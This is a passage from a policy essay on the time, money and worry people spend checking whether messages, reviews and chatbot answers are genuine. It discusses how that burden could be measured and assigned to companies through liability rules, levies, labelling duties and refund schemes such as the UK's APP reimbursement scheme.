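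| Part of the burden | Example | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking time | Looking up a parcel on the shop's site | Time diaries, device logs | Diaries miss short checks, and logs miss the reason for a visit |
| Money spent on protection | A paid call blocker | Household spending surveys | People may buy a product for several reasons |
| Genuine items rejected | Deleting a real delivery notice | Test messages that researchers know to be genuine | People who know about the test are warier |
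| Activities given up | Avoiding an unfamiliar shop | Interviews, real offers that people can take or refuse | People forget what they didn't do |
| Worry | Fear for a parent's savings | The same survey questions every year | News stories affect the answers |

Most checks take only seconds, so time diaries, in which people write down what they did during each part of the day, would miss them. Researchers could instead send prompts to people's phones at random moments and ask whether they are checking if something is real. If people said yes to one prompt in 200, they would be spending about five minutes of a 16-hour day on checking. Device logs measure duration more precisely, but someone who opens a tracking page may be suspicious or just impatient. Asking people about a small random sample of their visits would help researchers tell which.

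Some people spend time checking things for others. Gallup interviewed a young man whose mother shows him every text that seems to come from a bank and asks if it is a scam. If she gets one in the morning, she waits until he is back from school, and he worries about what will happen if one day she doesn't wait. A survey that asked only the mother about her checking would miss the time her son spends on it.

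Wrongly rejected items are probably the easiest part of the burden to measure well. In the link-checking experiment by Lain and colleagues, people with no extra task handled 90.6% of the genuine emails correctly, while those who had to inspect the link first handled 82.1% correctly. In a longer version with three times as many genuine emails, the figures were 93.5% and 82.9%. The task stopped many phishing emails, but it also led people to mishandle roughly nine to eleven more genuine ones in every hundred. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to know what those emails were worth, since a newsletter is worth much less than a job offer.

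The activities people give up are harder to see. One woman told Gallup that after being cheated through a fake advertisement, she found the necklace and earrings she wanted for her daughter's birthday on another site but was afraid to buy them. An honest jeweller lost a sale, even though she lost no money that second time. Researchers could offer people a real discount at an unfamiliar but genuine shop and see how large it has to be before they accept. They would need a comparison group who had proof that the shop was genuine, since some people would decline simply because they didn't want the product.

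Researchers could also measure willingness to pay by asking people how much they would pay each month for a service that did all their checking. People tend to overstate this amount when the payment is hypothetical, so an offer they can actually buy would give better evidence. The amount would already include the time and worry they expect to save, so it can't be added to the other entries, but it could be used to check whether the sum of those entries is roughly right.

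Another set of questions comes from research on how people deal with government offices. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide administrative burden into learning costs, such as finding out which form to use, compliance costs, such as filling it in, and psychological costs, such as stress and shame. These categories fit especially well when people have to prove that they are genuine. A student accused of using AI has to find out how to appeal, collect her drafts, and live with her teacher's suspicion until somebody decides.

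Suppose that in one month a woman spends 90 minutes on checks, pays $5 for a call blocker and deletes two genuine messages worth $10 each. If her time is valued at the average wage, the total is about $77. She also decided against buying a necklace, and she often worries about her mother. Researchers could assign dollar values to these too, but a single total would be less informative than a short list of the separate items.

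### Counting only what AI adds

Even a perfect measure of the burden of checking would not isolate the part that generative AI caused, because people checked things before it existed. That part is the difference between the burden people have now and the burden they would have had without generative AI, and nobody can observe the latter.

Comparing losses before and after ChatGPT's release doesn't isolate AI's effect. Losses reported to the FTC rose from about $3 billion in 2020 to nearly $9 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. They then grew to $15.9 billion in 2025. The FTC attributes the trend largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. AI may have contributed to the later growth, but losses had already roughly tripled for other reasons.

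Surveys can be reliably compared only if they ask the same question. U.S. News' *Survey Nearly Half of Americans Receive Scam Messages Every Day* (2026) found that 46% of Americans received suspected scams daily. Gallup's figure was 41% and AP-NORC's was 58%, although all three surveys took place in the first two months of 2026. If one survey had used Gallup's wording last year and another had used AP-NORC's this year, the burden would seem to have risen by 17 percentage points even if it hadn't changed.

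Counting the scams that AI wrote would also mismeasure the burden. If a gang replaces ten human writers with a chatbot and sends the same number of texts, the count rises even though people receive no more texts than before. The count would miss the extra work of a man who double-checks a real call from his daughter because he has heard about voice cloning.

Measuring the burden from chatbots means comparing it with what people would have done instead. Someone who spends three minutes checking an answer may have saved fifteen minutes of searching through websites, some of which she would also have had to check. She still has to check the answer, but AI may have reduced the amount of checking she does overall.

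Researchers can better estimate how a change affects checking time when it reaches similar people at different times. A phone company could introduce a scam-call filter in randomly chosen towns first and in the rest six months later. Suppose weekly checking falls from 50 minutes to 38 in the first towns, and from 50 to 47 in the towns still waiting. The filter then saved about nine minutes a week, since checking fell by three minutes without it. The company should also count missed calls from schools and hospitals, because a filter could save even more time by blocking every call, including those people need.

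That experiment measures how much a filter relieves people, which isn't quite the same as how much AI burdens them. The launch of new AI tools could provide more direct evidence. If a voice-cloning tool began working well in Finnish a year before it did in Estonian, researchers could compare scam calls, checks and worry in the two countries over that year. Lerman and colleagues used a similar idea for online reviews. The comparison would be less reliable if Estonians read about the Finnish scams and became more careful too, or if the company chose Finnish first because demand was already growing there.

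Optional features can be studied another way. People who switch on Google's scam-call alert are probably more worried than others, so comparing them with people who leave it off could mislead. Google could instead remind a random half of its users to switch it on, then compare everyone who got the reminder with everyone who didn't. More people in the reminded half would have the alert on, but because the halves were chosen at random, both should be about equally worried to begin with.

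### Who carries more

Older people seem to face more scam attempts. Claims Journal reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about 70% of people aged 60 and over said a suspected scammer contacted them at least once a day, compared with about 40% of those under 30. Among people who had encountered scam attempts, AP-NORC found that 21% of the older group had encountered a scammer posing as a friend or relative, compared with 6% of the younger group.

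Older adults don't seem to be fooled more often. Gallup found similar rates in all age groups, and the FTC says that older adults report losing money at a lower rate than younger ones, although they may also be more inclined to report scams that failed. When they lose money, they lose more. People aged 60 and over made 14% of the AI-related complaints to the FBI but accounted for 39% of the losses, about $112,000 per complaint compared with $28,000 for everyone else. If older adults face more attempts but are not fooled more often, they may be doing more checking, or they may be ignoring unknown callers. Distinguishing between the two would require measuring the time they spend on checking.

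The clearest difference by income is in how much hardship a scam causes. Among scammed households, 58% of those earning less than $80,000 a year told Gallup that the scam caused moderate or severe hardship, compared with 46% overall. People with lower incomes were also somewhat more likely to be scammed. They have more reason to check because being scammed does them more harm.

Researchers usually value time by pricing each person's hour at their own wage, which understates the burden on low-paid people. An hour of checking by a cleaner who earns $14.50 an hour then counts for less than half as much as an hour by someone on the average wage. A filter that saved rich people's time would also look like a better investment than one that saved poor people the same amount of time. Researchers can avoid this by using one hourly value for everyone or by reporting only the hours.

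There is much less evidence on language. *International Students and Scams* (2025), a small survey, found that 18.8% of participants had lost personal information, money or something else of value to a scam. One participant was very frightened by how much the sender of an email knew about them, and another found out that an email was fake by contacting the company it claimed to come from. These students may have had extra trouble judging what a real American bank or employer would ask for, but the figures include no comparison with students who grew up in the United States. Among Hispanic adults, 31% told Gallup that they often worry about someone close to them losing money, compared with 25% of all adults, but many Hispanic adults speak English as their first language.

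The 19 interviews with blind people who use AI tools show how disability can make checking harder, but they can't show how much longer it takes. The FBI breaks down its complaints by age and state, but not by disability. A study could fill the gap fairly cheaply by timing people who use screen readers and people who don't as they check the same 20 messages and answers. It should include enough people with each kind of impairment, because deaf people and blind people will have trouble with different items.

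### Figures that could be manipulated

A company or government that has to meet a target has a reason to improve the figure by the easiest means. Reported losses would fall if losses were harder to report. The added difficulty would be easy to miss, since 65% of Americans told Gallup that they wouldn't know where to report a $5,000 scam. An organisation campaigning for stricter rules has a reason to make the figure larger, and may choose the largest multiplier to estimate unreported losses.

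Checking time is useful only alongside a count of the mistakes people go on to believe. It is risky as a target by itself because a search company could reduce it by shrinking the links under an answer or making the answer sound more certain, and people would then check less and believe more errors. If a regulator treated clicks on sources as a sign of careful reading, the company could also raise that number by opening a source automatically.

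The number of fakes blocked, which platforms like to publish, is a poor measure of the burden on users. It rises when more people post fakes, and a platform can inflate it by counting millions of crude ones that nobody would have believed. A platform can also catch nearly every fake by setting its filter so strictly that honest users have to spend time appealing. People's level of worry is also an unreliable measure, because an advertising campaign that told them their messages were secure could reduce it without stopping any scams.

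Test items are harder to manipulate if somebody outside the company makes them. Independent researchers could send a few hundred fake and genuine messages through a service each month, without telling the company which messages were tests, and count how many fakes reached people and how many genuine messages didn't. The researchers would have to keep changing the messages, or the company could learn to recognise the test.

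## How the burden can be assigned to companies

A company has little reason to save people checking time if it doesn't pay for that time. When ten million people spend time checking a chatbot's answers, the company loses no money. Lawyers and economists have dealt with similar problems, such as factory smoke and car accidents, and their ideas apply fairly well here.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

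In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to make the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest total cost, the "least-cost avoider", pay for it. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff added in 1972 that judges can simply ask who is best placed to compare the costs of accidents and prevention and act on the result, without working out the best precaution themselves. A chatbot's provider can test how often its answers are wrong and try out fixes, while a person asking it about her medication can do neither.

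Suppose a provider's chatbot often links to pages that don't support its answers, and ten million people each spend two minutes checking the links. That is about 333,000 hours, worth $5 million at $15 an hour. If the provider could make this checking unnecessary by spending $2 million on a program that compares every answer with its sources before users see it, the provider would be the least-cost avoider.

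The checking costs 50 cents per person, and the safeguard costs 20 cents. Since 20 cents pays for 48 seconds of a person's time, the safeguard is worthwhile if it saves each person more than 48 seconds on average. If people only glance at the links for 20 seconds, the whole burden is about $833,000, which is less than the safeguard costs. Whether the safeguard is worthwhile therefore depends on how long people spend checking, which hardly anyone has measured.

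The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that people can solve such problems by bargaining if bargaining is easy. The ten million could pool their money and pay the provider $2 million to add the program, but none of them will organise or sue over 50 cents.

### Negligence, strict liability and charges

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. A third method, which the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920, is a tax equal to the cost an activity imposes on other people, in this case 50 cents for each person who has to check.

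The table assumes that the safeguard would end all the checking.

| Rule | If the safeguard costs $2 million | If it costs $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Not added; people lose $5 million of time | Not added; people lose $5 million of time |
| Negligence | Added; provider pays $2 million | Not added; people lose $5 million of time |
| Strict liability | Added; provider pays $2 million | Not added; provider pays people $5 million |
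| Charge | Added; provider pays $2 million | Not added; provider pays the government $5 million |

The choice of rule doesn't matter much for the cheaper safeguard, as long as some rule applies. With the more expensive one, a careful provider owes nothing under negligence, so it has no reason to consider whether the chatbot is worth releasing. Strict liability or a charge would make it drop a chatbot that earned only $3 million. Dropping it could be a mistake too, if users got more than $2 million of benefit that the provider couldn't charge for.

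People who use a chatbot get some benefit from the time they spend checking its answers and can stop using it, while people who receive fake parcel texts get nothing in return. The case for strict liability or a charge is therefore stronger for tools that mostly burden people who don't use them.

The EU is about to extend strict liability to software. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay when a defect injures someone, damages property or destroys data, but it doesn't cover lost time. It also doesn't treat information as a product, so lawyers will probably argue over whether it covers an AI system's wrong answer about medication.

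### Duties to mark AI content

Rules that require companies to mark AI-generated content are meant to make checking easier, but they don't make anyone pay for it. The broadest is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

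Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The law firm Reed Smith notes that nobody has to mark output or deepfakes made before 2 August. A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Under the Act's rule on public-interest text, a deployer needn't label the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A news site can therefore either check an AI-written article itself, which saves thousands of readers some work, or tell readers that AI wrote it and leave the checking to them.

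Article 50 still leaves ordinary recipients with some checking to do. Someone who makes a fake video of the mayor at home as a joke is not a deployer, so he has no duty to label it. A criminal will ignore the duty. Article 50 also doesn't require platforms to read the marks, and recipients save no time if the marks go unread.

California's AI Transparency Act covers providers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment set August 2026 as the starting date. It also requires large platforms, from January 2027, to check posts for provenance data and show users what they find.

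Chinese platforms have had a similar duty since September 2025. Providers must add visible labels to content that could mislead people, and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and tell viewers when content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader says that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only finds traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected. Viewers can then tell how strong the evidence is, but they still have to decide for themselves whether suspected content is AI-generated.

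### Refunds for scam victims

Refund schemes make companies pay for customers' losses, and so far those companies are mostly banks. The UK scheme covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer persuades someone to send a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. A bank can withhold up to £100, and can refuse a customer who didn't take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves.

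This is close to strict liability, and the first results are fairly good. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, compared the scheme's first year with 2023. Losses on domestic transfers fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Victims got back 65% of losses, up from 54%. PSR (2026) gives a higher figure of 88%, or £316 million over 18 months, because it excludes claims that the scheme doesn't cover.

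Before the scheme, a bank that received stolen money generally paid nothing. Once receiving banks had to pay half, the five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Calabresi's theory would predict this, since the worst firms had the most to gain from stopping criminals from using their accounts. Some of the difference could be chance, because firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway. The scheme also began everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group.

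The firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and paperwork, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But scam losses on international transfers, which the scheme excludes, rose by £39 million a year. If the scheme caused that whole rise, and if scams that victims haven't yet reported fell as much as the others, the net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true benefit is positive, because AI would probably have increased fraud without the scheme. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how much fraud there would have been.

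Other countries make victims meet harder conditions. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation isn't law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, and that Parliament still has to vote. Finologee, a payments software firm, says the rules will generally apply only 21 months after the regulation enters into force.

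Article 59 of the European Parliament's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026) gives consumers a full refund if a scammer posed as their bank, using a phone number, website or other channel that seemed to be the bank's. Consumers must report the fraud to the police, and the bank can refuse the refund only if it proves fraud or gross negligence by the consumer. In other scams, a victim who authorised the payment can avoid the loss if the bank had good reason to suspect fraud but let the payment through.

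Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers scams in which a victim enters login details on a fake website and the scammer takes the victim's money. The bank pays if it failed to carry out a listed duty, such as sending an alert about the transaction. If the bank carried out its duties but the phone company failed to carry out one of its own, such as filtering scam texts, the phone company pays. If both carried out their duties, the victim bears the loss.

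Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The framework sets duties for banks, phone companies and digital platforms once the government has designated each industry. Victims can claim compensation from a company that broke its duties. Both this framework and Singapore's work more like negligence law, since a company that follows the rules owes nothing.

The differences are easiest to see for a mother who transfers money after hearing a clone of her son's voice.

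| Scheme | Does she get her money back? |
|---|---|
| UK | Usually, if the money went to another person's account in the UK |
| EU (planned) | Not under Article 59, because the caller didn't pose as her bank; possibly if the bank had reason to suspect fraud |
| Singapore | Not under the framework, because she made the payment herself |
| Australia | Only if a company broke its duties |

In none of the four does the company that made the voice-cloning tool have to contribute to a refund.

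### Where scams start

Online platforms can stop a scam earlier than banks can. Frontier Economics cites figures from 2024 in which 69% of UK cases, accounting for 30% of the money lost, began on online platforms. Another 12% of cases, accounting for 31% of the money, began with calls and texts. A platform that removed a fake advertisement would spare everyone who would otherwise have seen it the work of judging it, while a bank can only stop the few who try to pay.

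The PSR says that tech and telecoms firms must help tackle scams. It plans to publish figures at the end of 2026 showing which platforms scammers use. Its formal consultation on changes to the refund scheme is due in December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

When EU negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced that platforms would have to compensate banks if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The articles on impersonation fraud and cooperation with platforms in the agreed text don't set out such a duty, so it isn't clear how a bank would claim compensation. They do, however, require very large platforms to ask advertisers of financial services for proof of authorisation and try to verify it, which moves a check from millions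 of people to one company.

Another article requires phone companies and very large platforms to tell users how to identify fraud and what precautions to take. This advice is useful, but it adds to the work users already have.

*Shared Liability*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, opposed an earlier proposal to make platforms and phone companies liable. It argues that banks oversee and control the payments, and that the proposal would shift responsibility to industries outside payments. This is a fair point about the last step of a scam, because a phone company can't see that a customer is about to send £5,000 to a stranger. But the company may be able to detect that a caller is falsely claiming to be from her bank.

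### The company that made the review writer

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a function for writing reviews and testimonials. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving its users the means to deceive people. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC alleged that the tool could produce unlimited detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. It also alleged that the function had practically no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and an order in December 2024 banned it from offering any service that writes reviews.

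Two Republican FTC commissioners dissented. Andrew Ferguson warned that treating an AI tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". Melissa Holyoak objected that the agency had speculated about harm instead of proving it.

In December 2025 the FTC, by then reduced to Ferguson as chair and one other commissioner, cancelled the order. Rytr hadn't asked for this, though it agreed. According to the two commissioners, the complaint didn't allege that Rytr had deceived anyone, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or should have known about deceptive uses. They argued that if possible misuse were enough, the makers of pencils and printers would be liable too. They also found no evidence of substantial injury to consumers and concluded that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

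The FTC went from completely banning Rytr's review-writing function to not restricting it at all, without settling on anything in between. When it lifted the ban, it was right that the function had honest uses, since some real customers have AI turn their own notes into a review. But no customer needs tens of thousands of reviews of their own purchases, and Rytr could see how many each account produced. A monthly limit would have cost Rytr little and provided a safeguard without affecting honest customers.

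An older case shows when a toolmaker can be liable. In 2010 a US appeals court upheld a judgment against Neovi, whose website let people create cheques with little proof that they owned the bank account. Neovi had good reason to know that fraudsters were using the site heavily. A company that runs its software online often has this kind of knowledge about particular customers, unlike a pencil maker.

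### Bans on fake reviews

US policy now focuses on the people who post or buy fake reviews. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned writing, buying or selling them, including AI-written ones, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. On the day it cancelled the Rytr order, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations, according to Hogan Lovells. The rule doesn't make a website liable merely for hosting other people's reviews.

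The UK has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The regulator can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Since 2022, the EU has required businesses that say their reviews come from real buyers to take reasonable steps to check this.

The British approach fits Calabresi's idea best. A marketplace can spot suspicious reviewers far more easily than a shopper can, and a regulator can investigate only a few sellers. How much checking this saves shoppers will depend on what counts as "reasonable steps". A marketplace could remove only the crudest fakes and claim to have done something, while leaving up the ones that take shoppers longest to judge.

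### Whose time counts

Most of these rules either require a label or compensate people who lose money. A woman who checks a text message about a parcel, finds that it is fake and deletes it gets nothing from any of them.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it count the time of people who lost no money? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers | No, though good labels may save some |
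| California and Chinese marking rules | Providers and platforms | No, though platforms must do some checking |
| UK refund scheme | Banks and payment firms | No |
| Singapore and Australia | Banks and phone companies; in Australia also platforms | No, though they must block some scams |
| Fake review bans | Sellers and reviewers; in the UK also review sites | No |

One official estimate comes close. When the PSR planned the refund scheme, it expected delayed payments and extra questions to cost customers, most of whom would never be victims, £6 million to £25 million a year. But this estimate covers time lost to the safeguards rather than to scammers. Frontier Economics didn't include it in its own calculation. If it had, the main estimate, a gain of £17 million to £29 million, would have ranged from a loss of £8 million to a gain of £23 million.

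Some older American rules treat annoyance and precautions as harms. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a person can claim $500 for an illegal automated call without showing a financial loss. In 2024 the US communications regulator ruled that the Act covers calls with AI-generated voices. $500 is enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile, but the person has to find the caller, and scammers hide their identities.

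US courts have also considered whether people can sue over the precautions they take. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that people can't bring a case just because they spent money guarding against a harm that may never come. Two years later, an appeals court let customers of the retailer Neiman Marcus sue it after thieves stole their card details, partly because of the time they spent protecting themselves. Thieves had already targeted those customers, but someone who distrusts every parcel text because some are fake would find it much harder to show that a particular company caused her trouble.

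The FTC may be able to bring a case over lost time more easily than a private person can. Since 1980, its policy has been that a small harm to many people can count as substantial injury. In the Rytr case, neither side estimated how much time shoppers spend judging reviews. A regulator that could show that a million people each lost ten minutes would have better evidence than the original complaint had.

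### Four ways to assign the checking

The first proposal is for companies to complete a **burden impact assessment** before launching a product. Before US federal agencies can use a form, the Paperwork Reduction Act already makes them estimate how many hours it will take the public. A large provider could likewise estimate how many people will have to check its output, for how long, and how many errors they will still miss. For a voice-cloning tool, the estimate should include families who never use it but start calling back to confirm who rang.

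A company has a reason to underestimate the burden it places on people. Outside testers could repeat the measurement six months after launch, and a company whose estimate was far off could be required to pay for a safeguard it had rejected as too expensive. Without this follow-up, the assessment would probably go unread.

Legislators could also **limit disclaimers**. *Moffatt*, *Walters* and the Munich ruling leave it unclear how far a warning protects a company. A law could let a specific warning, such as "I couldn't open this link", count in the company's favour but give no weight to a general notice. It could also stop companies from relying on disclaimers against people who never saw them. UK consumer law already stops a business from using small print to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Under such a law, the provider in the example of the ten million readers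 couldn't skip the $2 million program, post a free notice instead and leave people with $5 million of checking.

A third option is a **levy**. The simplest version would take a share of large AI companies' revenue to fund shared services, such as a scam hotline or a public detector. Since 2022, the UK has charged larger banks and other regulated firms an economic crime levy to help fund work against money laundering. But a provider would owe the same amount whether or not it added safeguards, so the levy would give it no reason to add them.

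A charge tied to the measured burden would give the provider a financial reason to reduce it. Suppose testers found that a $2 million program cut checking from two minutes to 30 seconds. The charge would fall from $5 million to $1.25 million, saving the provider $3.75 million before the cost of the program. This works only if the measurement is good, and companies would have a strong incentive to manipulate it. A levy on each AI output would be easier to collect, but providers would pay as much for a condolence letter as for a scam.

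Under **default checks**, the law would require whoever passes an item on to run the available checks, as California and China require of platforms. A search company might have to compare each summary with the pages it cites, and a phone company might have to verify that a call showing a bank's number comes from that bank. This approach avoids having to put a price on people's time. It is probably the most practical of the four because one check can serve everyone who receives the item. Somebody would still have to decide which checks are good enough and update the list as scammers adapt.

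### Careless customers

Banks worry that people will stop being careful if someone else pays for their losses, a problem known as moral hazard. The EU text likewise warns that refunding every fraud might cause "moral hazard and a reduction in the customer's vigilance". It also says that payment firms have more means than consumers to stop fraud in which scammers fake a caller's number or email address.

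The UK figures show no sign of growing carelessness. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. That rate may understate carelessness, because banks told Frontier Economics that the standard was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. Also, only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the scheme, so most of them couldn't have become careless because of it.

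The earlier parcel-text example shows what could happen if they did know. With 1% of messages fake and a possible loss of $500, the woman's best choice was to check, which cost her $3.99 a message on average. If a bank refunds 65% of any loss, trusting every message costs her $1.75 a message and checking costs $2.69, so she stops checking. Banks would call this moral hazard, but it also relieves her of the burden.

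The bank's expected refunds would be $3.25 a message, which brings the total to $5.00, more than when she checked. Moving the burden therefore makes sense only if the bank can stop scams more cheaply than she can. It probably can for a scam text that thousands of its customers receive. For a large payment to a new account, asking the customer one question may still be the cheapest check, and rules can leave her responsible for answering honestly.

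### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it, so anyone can download the model, remove its watermark and use it offline. Article 50 applies to open-source systems too, but a regulator can't fine someone it can't identify. Strict rules for large providers could push scammers towards these models.

This is a strong objection to relying on marks or on liability for toolmakers, but a weaker one to placing duties on the companies that deliver messages and payments, because a scam text has to travel over a phone network whichever model wrote it. A bank can also freeze a suspicious account without knowing whether AI was involved. Still, only the developer of an open model can add a safeguard before release, so a burden assessment at that stage would be more useful than one for a product the company can correct later.

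### Many companies behind one scam

A single fake call imitating someone's son may involve a model provider, a voice-cloning service, a social network that hosted the son's videos, a phone company and two banks. Each can say that the others contributed more. Dividing the cost equally can leave every company with too little reason to act, even though it sounds fair.

In the $5 million example, suppose only one company can add the $2 million safeguard. If it splits the $5 million with one other company, its share is $2.5 million, so it will still add the safeguard. If three companies split it, each share is about $1.67 million, and with six it is about $830,000. Both are less than the safeguard costs, so the company won't add it. The UK scheme divides refunds between only two parties, which may be part of why it worked.

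A better rule would make the company that could have prevented the harm most cheaply pay for it, and let that company recover money from others that broke their own duties. Singapore's rule is simpler to apply. It considers the bank's liability first, then the phone company's, then the customer's, even when the phone company could have prevented the harm more cheaply by filtering texts. When no one can trace which company contributed to the harm, courts have occasionally divided damages by market share, as California's supreme court did in 1980 for makers of a harmful drug. This approach fits AI less well, since the largest provider may also have the best safeguards.

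### Blocking too much

If a company has to pay for every fake it lets through but nothing for the genuine items it blocks, it will block too much. Review sites will remove honest reviews, and banks will make customers justify legitimate payments, such as the purchase of a car.

UK losses of about £350 million a year from 35,000 scam payments a month average roughly £800 per payment. If a delay takes an honest customer half an hour, worth £7.50 at £15 an hour, a bank could hold about 100 genuine payments for every scam it stops before the lost time was worth more than the money saved. But some delays do far more harm than half an hour's lost time, for instance when a family loses a house because the deposit arrived late.

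The EU text deals with part of this. Under its rules, an unusual payment isn't by itself a reason to suspect fraud, and a bank that refuses a payment normally has to give its reasons. A platform could face similar duties when it removes a review or labels a photo as AI-generated. Companies could also pay a small fixed sum for each wrongly blocked item, so that they have a reason to avoid blocking legitimate items as well as letting bad ones through.

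### What it costs to build new things

Liability can stop useful products as well as harmful ones, which was the FTC's main worry about the Rytr order. Small firms are especially vulnerable because they have fewer customers to spread the cost over. In the UK, annual refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue for most firms in the sample. Three firms had larger increases, including one of 2.6% of revenue.

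The UK's share of global investment in financial technology fell from about 12% before 2023 to 7–8% since 2024, but Frontier Economics found no evidence that the scam refund rules caused this. Interest rates and nervous investors are more likely causes. The rules seem to have increased demand for anti-fraud software, so they may have redirected some innovation instead of stopping it. One year of data is too little to tell whether the rules kept new banks from opening.

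California's threshold of a million users exempts small providers, but a small voice-cloning service can burden many families. A threshold based on the number of people a product reaches, including those who never signed up, would fit the problem better. It would be harder to apply, though, because a provider knows how many customers it has but not how many people those customers call.
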